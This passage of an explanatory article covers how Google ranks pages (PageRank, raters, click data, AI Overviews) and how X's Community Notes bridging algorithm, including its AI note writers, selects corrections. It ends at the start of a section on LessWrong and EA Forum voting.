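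Each score depends on the others, so the software starts with equal scores and recalculates until they stop changing. Take three pages, where A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After one round | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.475 |
| Final score | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |

A and B each have one incoming link, but A scores nearly twice as high because its link comes from C, which has the highest score and gives its whole vote to A. B's link comes from A and carries only half of A's vote.

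The calculation does not use the pages' content. People link to a page because it is reliable, but also because it is famous, funny or outrageous, so the score measures a page's standing among other pages rather than its truth. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge-Based Trust* that 14 of 15 popular celebrity gossip sites had a PageRank in the top 15% of websites.

Google still uses PageRank as an input to its page quality score, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's September 2025 remedies ruling in the government's antitrust case against the company. The ruling quotes an internal document that describes PageRank as a signal "relating to distance from a known good source". The 1998 formula gave no page special status at the start. Measuring distance from trusted pages makes it harder to raise a page's score by building a ring of sites that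 link to each other, but someone has to decide which pages to trust.

### Raters and how Google tests a change

Google pays people to judge its search results so that it can tell whether a new version of the ranking is better. Shepard reports in *Introducing the Google Page Quality Rating Scorecard* that there are over 10,000 of these raters, and describes the two scores they assign. "Needs Met" measures how well a result helps the searcher, from "Fails to Meet" to "Fully Meets". "Page Quality" rates the page itself, including its trustworthiness, from "Lowest" to "Highest". An excellent article on diabetes could score high on Page Quality but would fail to meet the needs of someone looking for a library's opening hours.

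Google publishes its instructions for raters. The September 11, 2025 edition has 182 pages, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025). It revised the definitions of "Your Money or Your Life" topics, such as health and finance, where a bad page can do serious harm and raters apply stricter standards. Raters can't test a medical claim themselves, so they look at the reputation of the site and the author, and their trust scores partly measure that reputation.

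In a typical test, described in Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search*, a rater sees two sets of results for the same query, one from the current system and one from the proposed system. To compare systems over thousands of queries, engineers need to turn the grades into one number. A standard measure in search research is discounted cumulative gain, which divides each grade by a number that grows with its position on the page, because fewer people look further down:

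DCG = g₁/log₂2 + g₂/log₂3 + g₃/log₂4 + …

Suppose grades run from 0 for useless to 3 for ideal, and the current system shows three pages graded 1, 3 and 2, in that order. The divisors for the top three places are 1, 1.585 and 2, so the total is 1 + 1.89 + 1 = 3.89. If the proposed system shows the same pages in the order 3, 2, 1, it scores 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 = 4.76, the highest total possible with these pages. Dividing each total by that maximum makes easy and hard queries comparable, and gives 0.82 for the current system and 1 for the proposed one.

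The choice of formula also depends on a judgement about what searchers need. Another common version replaces each grade g with 2^g − 1, so that grades of 1, 2 and 3 count as 1, 3 and 7. This can change which set of results scores higher. With the plain formula, three decent pages graded 2, 2 and 1 score 3.76, more than the 3 scored by one ideal page followed by two useless ones (graded 3, 0 and 0). With the other version, the set with the ideal page scores higher, by 7 to 5.39. Someone reading opinions about a car might prefer the three decent pages, but someone who wants a phone number needs only the ideal one.

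Google has said for years that the ratings don't directly influence ranking. In May 2026, Google's John Mueller repeated that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking", in a post reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable. The guidelines do describe the pages Google wants its ranking to favour, since the company uses them to judge its own changes.

### What the antitrust case revealed about clicks

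Google also draws judgements from the people who search, and the antitrust case put much of the detail on record. A system called Navboost, which one witness described as "just a giant table", stores which results people clicked for each query. Google trains it on 13 months of searches from users worldwide, as much data as Bing receives in over 17 years. A larger log, called Glue, also covers maps, images and other features on the results page, and records how long people stay there and what they hover over. Google can also see whether someone returns to the results after visiting a page, and how quickly, which helps it tell whether the page was useful.

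RankEmbed is a machine-learning model that matches queries to pages by meaning, even when they share few words. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google trains it on part of 70 days of search logs, which include clicks, and on scores from human raters. A low rating doesn't itself lower the rated page's position, but it helps train a model that ranks many other pages. Google's statement that ratings have no direct influence is accurate, but website owners could easily take it to mean that ratings have no influence at all.

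Clicks and raters' judgments each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Clicks come in enormous numbers from people with a real need, but searchers choose a result before reading it, favour those near the top, and may be satisfied with a false answer. Raters read the page and look into its reputation, but they have to guess what a stranger meant by a query and can cover only a tiny share of queries. The weight each carries in the final ranking is not public. The court declined to make Google share its quality and popularity scores with rivals, partly because they reveal so much about how it ranks pages. Two exhibits suggested that the popularity score uses visits recorded by Google's Chrome browser as well as links.

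More click data doesn't always help much. RankEmbed was trained on a hundredth of the data used for earlier models and gave better results. An economic study cited in the ruling estimated that with Google's data, the share of Bing's desktop users who click on a result or an advertisement would rise only from 23.5% to 24.8%. The court thought the gain could be larger on mobile phones, where Bing is much weaker. Witnesses from smaller search engines said the data would help them most with rare queries. The court ordered Google to share the click data behind Glue and RankEmbed with qualified competitors, but not the raters' scores.

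### Ranking sites by the accuracy of their facts

Links, clicks and reputation are indirect evidence of accuracy. In 2015 Dong and colleagues, who worked at Google, tried to measure accuracy directly. Their software collected simple three-part claims from web pages, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". It then estimated which claims were true and how often each site was right.

The two estimates depend on each other, because a site is reliable if its facts are true and a fact is probably true if reliable sites state it. The software therefore alternates between them, much as PageRank does with its scores. In the basic version of the method, a site's claim multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by:

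n · A/(1 − A)

where A is the site's accuracy and n is the number of possible wrong answers. Suppose one site says that a bridge opened in 1912, two others say 1913, and n is 10. The method first assumes that every site is right 80% of the time. Each claim then has a weight of 40, so 1913 beats 1912 by 1,600 to 40 and has a 97% chance of being correct.

The software next looks at the sites' other facts. If they suggest that the first site is right 90% of the time and the other two only 40% each, the weights become 90 for 1912 and about 44 for 1913. The probabilities are then 63% and 31%, with the rest spread over the other nine years. The software sets each site's new accuracy to the average probability of its facts, and repeats the process until the numbers stop changing much.

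The harder problem was that the software misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong. In one illustration, five extraction programs read eight pages and gave Obama's nationality as "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, although only two of the pages said Kenya. The full model therefore also estimates how reliable each program is, so that a site doesn't lose trust because a program misread it.

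Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. The scores were almost unrelated to PageRank. The researchers checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 (on a scale of 0 to 1). All 15 gossip sites were in the bottom half for accuracy. The method evidently measured something that links don't, and could identify good sites that few people link to.

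Those 119 million pages were only about 6% of the total, however, because the software found too few facts on the rest. Twelve of the 100 sites failed the check because most of their facts were trivial, such as a Hindi film site's statement that each film was in Hindi. Sites also copy from each other, so a repeated error can look like independent agreement, which is the same weakness that undermines vote counts on Reddit. Dong and colleagues could not detect copies across billions of sources.

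The method also worked much better when it started from known facts. On a measure of how well it separated true facts from false ones, where 1 is perfect, the full model scored 0.44 when every site started with the same accuracy value and 0.69 when the starting values came largely from Freebase, a database of facts. The test also used Freebase to decide what was true, so some of that gain may only reflect agreement with the database. Another limitation is that a page can state every simple fact correctly and still recommend a treatment that doesn't work.

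Google said in 2015 that this was research and that it had no specific plans to use it in its products. There is no public sign that it has ranked sites this way since. Google maintains a store of facts, the Knowledge Graph, which covers five billion people, places and things and 500 billion connections between them. But it uses the Knowledge Graph to interpret queries and answer factual questions.

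### Have the results got worse?

Website owners adapt their pages to what they believe Google rewards, a practice called search-engine optimisation. Fortune (2024) put this business at $76 billion a year. Some of the work is harmless or helpful, such as adding clear headings that make a good page easier to find. But many sites earn a commission when a reader follows a link and buys something, so under the adversarial form of Goodhart's law they may gain more from ranking higher than from testing the products they recommend.

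In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues followed 7,392 product-review queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", between August 2022 and September 2023. They saved the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. For comparison, they also ran the queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks pages by matching words.

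| | Google | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with commission links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Pages identified as reviews | 54% | 59% | 59% | 39% |
| Spam sites among the most frequent sites | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |

On Google and Bing, pages nearer the top of the results had more commission links on average (a correlation of −0.99 between position and average number of links), but the links alone could not predict where a particular page would appear. Pages near the top also used more repetitive language. Google's results had more commission links than ChatNoir's partly because Google found more of the reviews that the queries asked for, and reviews often carry such links.

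Google's ranking updates removed spam sites, sometimes within days, but pages with commission links slowly regained ground between updates. Over the year, Google's results improved somewhat on this measure. Bing's worst pages started lower and improved more. The vocabulary of the results became more repetitive on all three engines. 404 Media's headline, *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*, therefore overstates the study's findings. Bevendorff and colleagues describe a continuing contest between search engines and spammers. They had no data from before 2022, covered only product reviews, and judged text by features such as repetition instead of asking readers whether it had helped them.

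There is less evidence for the years since. Search Engine Journal's *Why Google’s Spam Problem Is Getting Worse* argues that spam has returned on an unprecedented scale, particularly on expired domains that spammers buy for the reputation they had built up. This is one practitioner's judgement, and no comparable long-term measurement supports it.

### The dispute with publishers

Spammers can also exploit the reputation of a site that is still in use. A voucher company, for example, might pay a newspaper to host its pages because pages on the newspaper's site rank well. Google calls this site reputation abuse. It adopted a policy against the practice in March 2024 and extended it that November. Its staff can demote the offending pages by hand.

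Publishers objected that sponsored sections and product reviews are a normal source of income and that a demotion could remove them from search almost overnight. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, reports that the European Commission opened a case in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large platforms. Google called the investigation misguided and said it was protecting users from deceptive practices. But a breach can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and on August 28, 2026 Google gave way in Europe. Since August 30, manual demotions under its spam policy no longer affect what people see in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein.

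A European Commission spokesman welcomed the end of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers" (The Express Tribune, *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*, 2026). The policy still applies outside the European Economic Area, so the same page can appear in search results in Berlin but not in Boston (Rijo, *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, 2026).

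Both sides have a point, because a site's reputation is a poor guide to pages its editors didn't write, but involving a commercial partner doesn't make a page bad. The split between regions would make it possible to test whether European searchers are now less satisfied with these results, but only Google has the data.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google Search ranks Google's own services, such as shopping comparison and flight search, more favourably than other companies' services. The fine was €460 million, or 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*. The finding did not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google places above many of its results.

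### AI-written answers

Google's software produces an AI Overview by retrieving web pages and having a version of its Gemini model write a summary with links to some of them. AI Mode, which Google opened to all American users in 2025, replaces the list of results with a conversation. Ranking still helps determine which pages the model draws on, but many people now read only the summary. The US District Court for the District of Columbia noted that using retrieved pages makes a model's answers more accurate but doesn't fully prevent it from making things up.

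In September 2025, Google added examples of AI Overviews to its guidelines for raters. The new examples resemble the existing ones for featured snippets, which are passages quoted from a web page and shown at the top of the results. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* quotes Google as calling the update "minor". The raters' task has changed more than that word suggests, because a summary can combine several sound pages into a false statement, and a rater who checks only one source may not notice.

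Publishers complain mainly about lost visits. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a link inside the summary in 1%. When it had no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. AI summaries appeared more often for long queries and full questions, so differences between the searches may explain part of the gap.

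Google called Pew's method flawed and its set of queries unrepresentative. In August 2025 Liz Reid, its head of search, wrote that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier and that "quality clicks", after which people don't quickly return to the results, had risen slightly. She gave no figures. Particular publishers could have lost heavily even if the total was stable, and Reid acknowledged that traffic was moving from some sites to others, such as forums and video sites.

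Fewer clicks could also weaken one of the measurements Google uses to rank results. Someone who reads a summary and leaves without clicking may have found the answer, given up, or believed something false, and Navboost's click counts are the same in all three cases.

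## Community Notes: agreement across political divides as a test of accuracy

Google's raters judge a page partly by its reputation because they can't check every claim on it. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, uses a different indirect test. Ordinary users write short corrections to misleading posts, and X displays a correction only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. Researchers call this principle bridging, and some have proposed using it to rank whole feeds. X started the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Meta has since copied it, and YouTube and TikTok have tried similar features.

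The scoring is based on the assumption that political opponents will rarely agree on a correction unless it is sound, and no step measures whether a note is true.

### How a note gets published

Any X user can apply to become a contributor, but new contributors may only rate other people's notes. They may write their own once they have a rating score of 5, which they earn by helping five notes reach a verdict (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, *Community Notes*, 2025). They can lose that right, for instance if at least three of their last five notes end up rated unhelpful.

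A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a note and links to a source. Other contributors rate the note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful" and tick their reasons. Software recalculates the scores about once an hour and gives every note one of three statuses: Helpful, Not Helpful or Needs More Ratings. Only notes with Helpful status appear publicly under the post. A note's status can change for two weeks, after which X normally locks it.

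Until February 2022, X used a form of majority rule. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, give the threshold as 84% Helpful ratings. Contributors tended to approve notes from their own political side, so whichever side turned up in greater numbers could decide the outcome. X replaced the rule with a statistical model that predicts each rating from four quantities:

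predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

"Helpful" counts as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0. The overall mean is μ, and iᵤ is the rater's leniency, or how much more readily than average they approve of notes. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ, and their product is positive when the viewpoints are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms.

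The software chooses all these numbers together, for every rater and note, to make the following total as small as possible:

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 · (μ² + Σiᵤ² + Σiₙ²) + 0.03 · (Σfᵤ² + Σfₙ²)

The second and third parts are penalties that keep the estimates close to zero unless the ratings justify moving them. Because the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, the software attributes as much of the approval as it can to shared viewpoints. In X's main model, a note needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and must meet further conditions. X runs variants of the model for newer regions, smaller language communities and certain topics.

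The software estimates raters' viewpoints from their past ratings alone, without political labels, so it finds whichever division best explains those ratings. An expert consulted for the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* pointed out that in some countries this could be a division between fans and critics of a football star. Research on X in 13 countries found that the division matches the left–right divide.

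### Why praise from one side isn't enough

Suppose 40 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 have a viewpoint of +1, and that the mean and leniency add up to 0.2 for each of them. A Helpful rating is then 0.8 above what the model would otherwise expect, and a Not Helpful rating is 0.2 below. Holding the raters' numbers fixed and applying the penalties at the strength they have in X's software gives these results:

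| Note | Helpful ratings from the −1 side | Helpful ratings from the +1 side | Share Helpful | Helpfulness | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 67% | 0.26 | −0.50 |
| B | 20 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 67% | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| A, after 80 more ratings from its own side | 120 of 120 | 0 of 20 | 86% | 0.27 | −0.51 |

Notes A and B have the same approval rate, but only B's helpfulness score passes 0.40. The model can explain A's ratings almost entirely by which side the raters are on. With A's viewpoint at −0.50, the model predicts a rating of 0.96 from one side and −0.04 from the other, which leaves little for the helpfulness term to explain. Another 80 Helpful ratings from the same side raise A's approval to 86%, which was enough under the old majority rule, but they raise its helpfulness score by only 0.01. The two sides have almost equal influence on the score, even when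 one has six times as many raters.

### The effect of having few ratings

The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it works as if every note began with about nine extra ratings, all of them neutral. If a note has k real ratings, and r̄ is the average amount by which they exceed what the mean, the raters' leniency and their viewpoints predict, then:

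helpfulness = r̄ · k / (k + 8.97)

For a note to reach 0.40, its average r̄ therefore has to be at least 0.40 · (1 + 8.97/k), which is about 0.76 with 10 ratings and 0.47 with 50. If a Helpful rating is worth 0.8 and a Not Helpful one −0.2, as in the example, and viewpoint has no effect, a note with 10 ratings needs all of them to be Helpful, while a note with 50 needs only 34.

This caution makes it harder for a few lucky or coordinated ratings to publish a note, but it also leaves many well-received notes waiting. Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that met every other condition of the main model and lacked only the required helpfulness score. About a third of them had a high enough average but too few ratings. Among the notes in that third that were at least six months old, 69% received no ratings after their third day.

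Mild approval can lower a note's score. In the example, a "Somewhat Helpful" rating is 0.3 above expectation, but it lowers the average for a note exactly at the 0.40 threshold and pushes the score below that threshold.

### How many notes appear, and how soon

X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, according to Laprevotte. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, cites a similar share, 8.3%, for January 2021 to January 2025, but it also cites another analysis that put the average delay at 65.7 hours. Both delays are much longer than the half-life of reposts on X, which Bertani and colleagues put at roughly six hours. Studies cited by Laprevotte found that notes typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened.

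Posts spread more slowly once a note appears on them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite one study that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note was attached and another that found an average drop of 62%. But if a post has already had 80% of the reposts it would get without a note, a note that halves the rest reduces the total by only 10%. Research cited by Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that posts received about 50% fewer reposts when the note came within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer when it came after about 48 hours.

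The evidence on accuracy is encouraging. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, report that medical professionals judged 97% of the notes they checked about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. In an early comparison, notes and professional fact-checkers agreed far more often than they disagreed. Neither result shows that bridging selects better notes than a majority vote would. Bertani and colleagues tested this by asking ten outside evaluators to judge 80 notes from before the 2022 change and 80 from after it. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). Fewer notes received a verdict under the new rule.

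Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed and found that 30.2% later lost their Helpful status and were no longer shown. This happened more often to notes on posts about health or politics and on posts by influential authors. The number of ratings rose sharply as soon as a note became visible. People who usually agreed with the note's author gave it more support, while people who usually disagreed gave it more negative ratings.

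Some of these reversals may be corrections, since X displayed the notes on limited evidence and later ratings added more. But the later ratings come from people who have just seen the note under a post they may care about, and these ratings split more by viewpoint than the earlier ones did. A note can therefore lose its status because displaying it drew ratings from opponents, even if no one has found an error in it.

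### AI writers

On September 2, 2025, X admitted the first AI program that writes notes. Outsiders can run such programs, but human contributors still rate every note. The largest program is X's own Community Writer, which uses versions of the Grok model. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X displayed, while its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings, according to Miller and colleagues. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI programs and 30% had notes only from people. The number of Helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the year after X admitted the first AI program.

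The Community Writer first predicts which posts are likely to get a Helpful note. It researches those posts and drafts several notes, and other models discard drafts that seem weak, partly by comparing screenshots of the sources with the post. After submitting a note, the program checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it looks unlikely to be rated Helpful, sometimes after only three ratings. Deletion saves contributors' time and helps explain why the program uses so few of their ratings.

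X also limits how many notes each AI writer may submit, based on its "hit rate", which is the number of Helpful notes minus the number of Not Helpful ones, divided by all its notes. An AI writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. This discourages spam, but it also rewards AI writers for choosing posts on which raters will agree. They have little to gain from writing notes on misleading posts that divide people, even when the facts are clear.

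*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that 14.1% of AI-written notes reached Helpful status, compared with 9.0% of human-written ones. This doesn't establish that AI programs write better notes, because people and programs choose different posts to write notes on. A field evaluation cited by Miller and colleagues allowed for differences in the number of ratings and still found that one AI writer's notes were better than the human average.

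Since February 2026, X has also offered collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' suggestions. Revision made the notes more helpful on average, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached Helpful status. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. Most contributors who rated a first version did not return to rate the second, so much of the support for each revision had to come from new raters. About three-quarters of the posts with a collaborative note had no other proposed note, which suggests that the feature covers posts that other writers don't.

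### Meta's version

Meta built its programme from X's published code when it ended professional fact-checking in the United States in 2025. Under the rules in Meta's *Community Notes*, a note on Facebook, Instagram or Threads may have up to 500 characters and must link to a source. Contributors must be adults with an account more than six months old. Facebook used to show posts to fewer people if fact-checkers had rated them false, but a community note does not affect a post's distribution.

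Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* (2025) reports that more than 70,000 contributors had written over 15,000 notes by September 10, 2025, and that Meta had published 6% of them. That is about one note written for every five contributors, and fewer than a thousand notes published. The programme was only months old at the time.

Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries it should leave out if it expanded the programme. In March 2026 the Board advised against introducing notes in countries with repressive governments, ongoing conflicts or a record of organised disinformation, at least until Meta could show that its safeguards worked. It also doubted that a single axis could represent societies divided by religion, language and caste as well as politics. In such a society, several groups within the majority might agree on a misleading note about a minority, and the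 software could count this as agreement across the main divide. A June 2026 update to Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2025) describes expansion abroad as still under consideration.

### True claims that divide people

Accurate notes often fail the test of agreement, which suggests that agreement is not a good test of truth. The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts for which contributors had proposed accurate notes, and X never displayed the notes for 74% of these posts. According to Stewart and colleagues, the posts concerned elections, so the figure probably overstates the problem for less divisive subjects.

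Publication rates differ widely by topic. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted X's basic model to 213 million ratings and sorted some of the notes by keyword:

| Topic | Share of notes published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Climate | 8.7% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
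| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

Readers see the most corrections on subjects where people are least likely to dispute them, such as scams. Notes on scams may be better, since a fake giveaway is easy to expose. But the model would produce a similar pattern even if notes on every topic were equally accurate, because almost nobody has a political reason to defend a scam.

People also disagree along lines other than left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second axis of disagreement, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and established news outlets. To check that it was real, they hid some of the ratings and tried to predict them. Adding the second axis to the model reduced the prediction error by 6%, while adding a third axis reduced it by only 0.3%.

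They then examined notes with at least 100 ratings that left- and right-leaning users had rated similarly. X had published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second axis and 11.7% of those that caused the most. For example, a note about vaccines could persuade both conservatives and progressives who trust health agencies but go unpublished because people who distrust the agencies reject it.

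Some of these notes may have deserved to fail, and a model with two axes would still give them low helpfulness scores. X would have to choose between requiring agreement across both axes, which would hide more notes that are accurate but divisive, and accepting agreement across either one, which would let through more notes that are partisan.

People on both sides can also share a misconception, in which case a note that repeats it could pass and a note that corrects it could fail. Balancing the two sides removes only the errors on which they differ, and, as with Condorcet's theorem on majorities, adding raters doesn't help when they all make the same mistake.

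### Claims that too few people rate

Of the notes with the status Needs More Ratings, 54% have fewer than the ten ratings that Miller and colleagues describe as the effective minimum for publication. A reader who sees no note under a post can't tell whether raters rejected a correction, failed to agree on one or never looked at it. Psychologists have found that putting warnings on some false headlines makes those without warnings seem more accurate, so gaps in coverage could mislead people.

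Small language communities are particularly likely to have too few raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of all notes in their data. The median Greek note had 19 ratings, against 37 for all notes. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%. The main obstacle was therefore a shortage of raters rather than greater disagreement among them.

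Letting readers ask for notes has helped only a little. X alerts its most successful note writers when enough people request a note on a post. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,685 English-language posts with at least five requests each. About 54% received a note, but the researchers estimate that the requests prompted about an eighth of those notes. Political posts were less likely than others to receive a note.

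### Raters who learn to match the verdict

The model can detect agreement between opponents only if raters report what they think. In September 2022, X introduced a score called Rating Impact, which rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's final verdict and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need this score to earn the right to write notes. A contributor who expects to be outvoted therefore has a reason to rate the way they think the verdict will go.

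Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for signs that this had happened. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% before October 2022 to 36.2% afterwards, and those who remained on that side moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

The share of notes that ended up rated Helpful rose much less on controversial topics (from 6.1% to 12.6%) than on others (from 6.2% to 19.9%). X had also relaxed its definition of helpfulness at about that time, which explains why both shares rose. This could also explain part of the difference between the two increases, if notes on uncontroversial topics had been closer to the old threshold.

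The researchers express the incentive as a formula:

reported rating = ρ · own opinion + (1 − ρ) · expected verdict

Here ρ is the weight a rater gives to their own opinion, and in the model it is lower for more controversial notes. Someone who considers a note fully helpful (1), expects the verdict to be Not Helpful (0) and has a ρ of 0.6 will report 0.6. X's model recovers each note's underlying helpfulness if everyone reports their own opinion, given enough ratings and some standard assumptions. When people adjust their reports towards the verdict they expect, the estimates become biased, most of all for controversial notes.

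Bertani and colleagues had found a similar shift towards the centre after X adopted bridging in early 2022, and they interpret it as reduced polarization. Contributors were less clearly split into two camps, although a larger share of their ratings of each other's notes was negative. The two interpretations are hard to separate because the recorded rating is the same whether a rater who approves an opponent's note has become more fair-minded or is only predicting the verdict. Neither study had a comparison group that stayed under the old rules, and the programme was also growing quickly.

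Simulations suggest that a coordinated minority of raters can keep helpful notes from being published, because a note needs support from both sides.

### Proposed repairs

Laprevotte proposes deciding whether to publish a new note by comparing its ratings with those of notes that X has already published. The comparison uses eight measures, four for each side: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the centre. To qualify, a note must do at least as well on all eight as five published notes, and it must have a minimum amount of support. No note that X has rejected may match or beat it on all eight, and it must still qualify after one more strongly negative rating.

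Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 recent notes under this rule. It approved 75.4% of the notes that X had published and 35,945 that X had not. When the rule and X both approved a note, the rule did so a median of 0.9 hours sooner. To check the notes' quality, Laprevotte used ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random. These contributors rated the additional notes Helpful 85.8% of the time, almost the same as the 86.5% for notes that X had published but the rule did not approve, but below the 90.8% for all of X's published notes. The replay can't show how people would have rated the additional notes once they were public. The rule would make it easier for coordinated accounts to promote a note, though harder for them to suppress one.

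Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings stay close to what the model predicts for someone with their viewpoint. A consistent rater in the minority keeps their influence even if they disagree with most verdicts, so they have less reason to imitate the majority. In tests on later ratings, the method reduced the median prediction error by 28% and the average error by 6%. However, it predicts ratings rather than facts, and it could also give more weight to someone who always rejects notes from the other side, because that person is very predictable.

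Professional fact-checkers could supply some of the outside evidence that these methods lack. Stewart and colleagues cite a report that found X had published 12% of the notes that cited a professional fact-check, compared with 8.3% of all notes. A European fact-checkers' association suggested to the Oversight Board that notes by certified fact-checkers could skip the vote, or that their ratings could count for more. Either change would help accurate but divisive notes get published, but would also bring back the complaint that experts are biased, which led Meta to adopt community notes.

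### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a voting rule that can choose a minority's answer when the majority is wrong. It asks everyone which answer is right and what share of other people will give each answer. It then picks the answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted.

Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes because it is the state's best-known city. They expect 85% of others to agree. The remaining 35% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but expect 70% to say yes because the mistake is common. The average prediction for yes is 0.65 × 85 + 0.35 × 70, or about 80%. Only 65% said yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular and wins.

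The method works because people predict the vote without being sure which answer is true. Perhaps 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, but only 65% say yes because it isn't. Anyone who gives some weight to both possibilities will predict a figure between 65% and 90%. The average prediction is therefore too high for the wrong answer and too low for the right one. This argument holds only if people share the same background knowledge about how others would vote in each case. In tests that included state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

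For Community Notes, a second question would let raters record the verdict they expect separately, so they would have less need to mix it into their own rating. But the rule assumes that people share background knowledge, which is often untrue in political disputes. Suppose 20% of people believe a false conspiracy theory and expect 30% of others to agree, while everyone else expects only 5% to believe it. The average prediction is 10%, so the theory is twice as common as predicted and the rule would classify it as true. Raters could also change the outcome by misreporting their predictions. Community Notes doesn't collect such predictions, so researchers can't test the rule on its existing data.

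## LessWrong and the EA Forum: separate votes for quality and agreement

Community Notes collects one rating from each reader and uses statistics to separate a note's quality from the rater's politics. Two discussion forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), let readers make a similar separation themselves, with separate votes on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it.

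LessWrong, founded in 2009, hosts long posts about reasoning and, increasingly, the risks of AI. Its team wants users to build on each other's ideas instead of chasing the news. The EA Forum is for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, runs it and hopes the discussions there will influence where funding and talent go, according to *The Featured page* (2026). The two sites used the same code until recently, as *EA Forum Update* explains, and their voting rules are still similar.

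### Karma and the weight of a vote

The score of a post or comment is called karma. Users also build up karma of their own from votes on what they write, and the more they have, the more their votes count. A normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 from someone with at least 1,000 karma. Holding the button down casts a strong vote. LessWrong's scale for strong votes, documented by jimrandomh and other contributors, is the same as the one the EA Forum publishes:

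| Voter's karma | Points per strong vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

A post's karma total can therefore differ from the number of people who voted on it. In a listing from LessWrong (2024), one essay had 304 points from 196 votes, or about 1.6 points per vote, and another post had 59 points from 25 votes, or about 2.4 per vote. The traditional front page ranks posts by karma and age, much as Hacker News does, so one strong vote from an established user can move a new post above several others.

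### A second vote on comments

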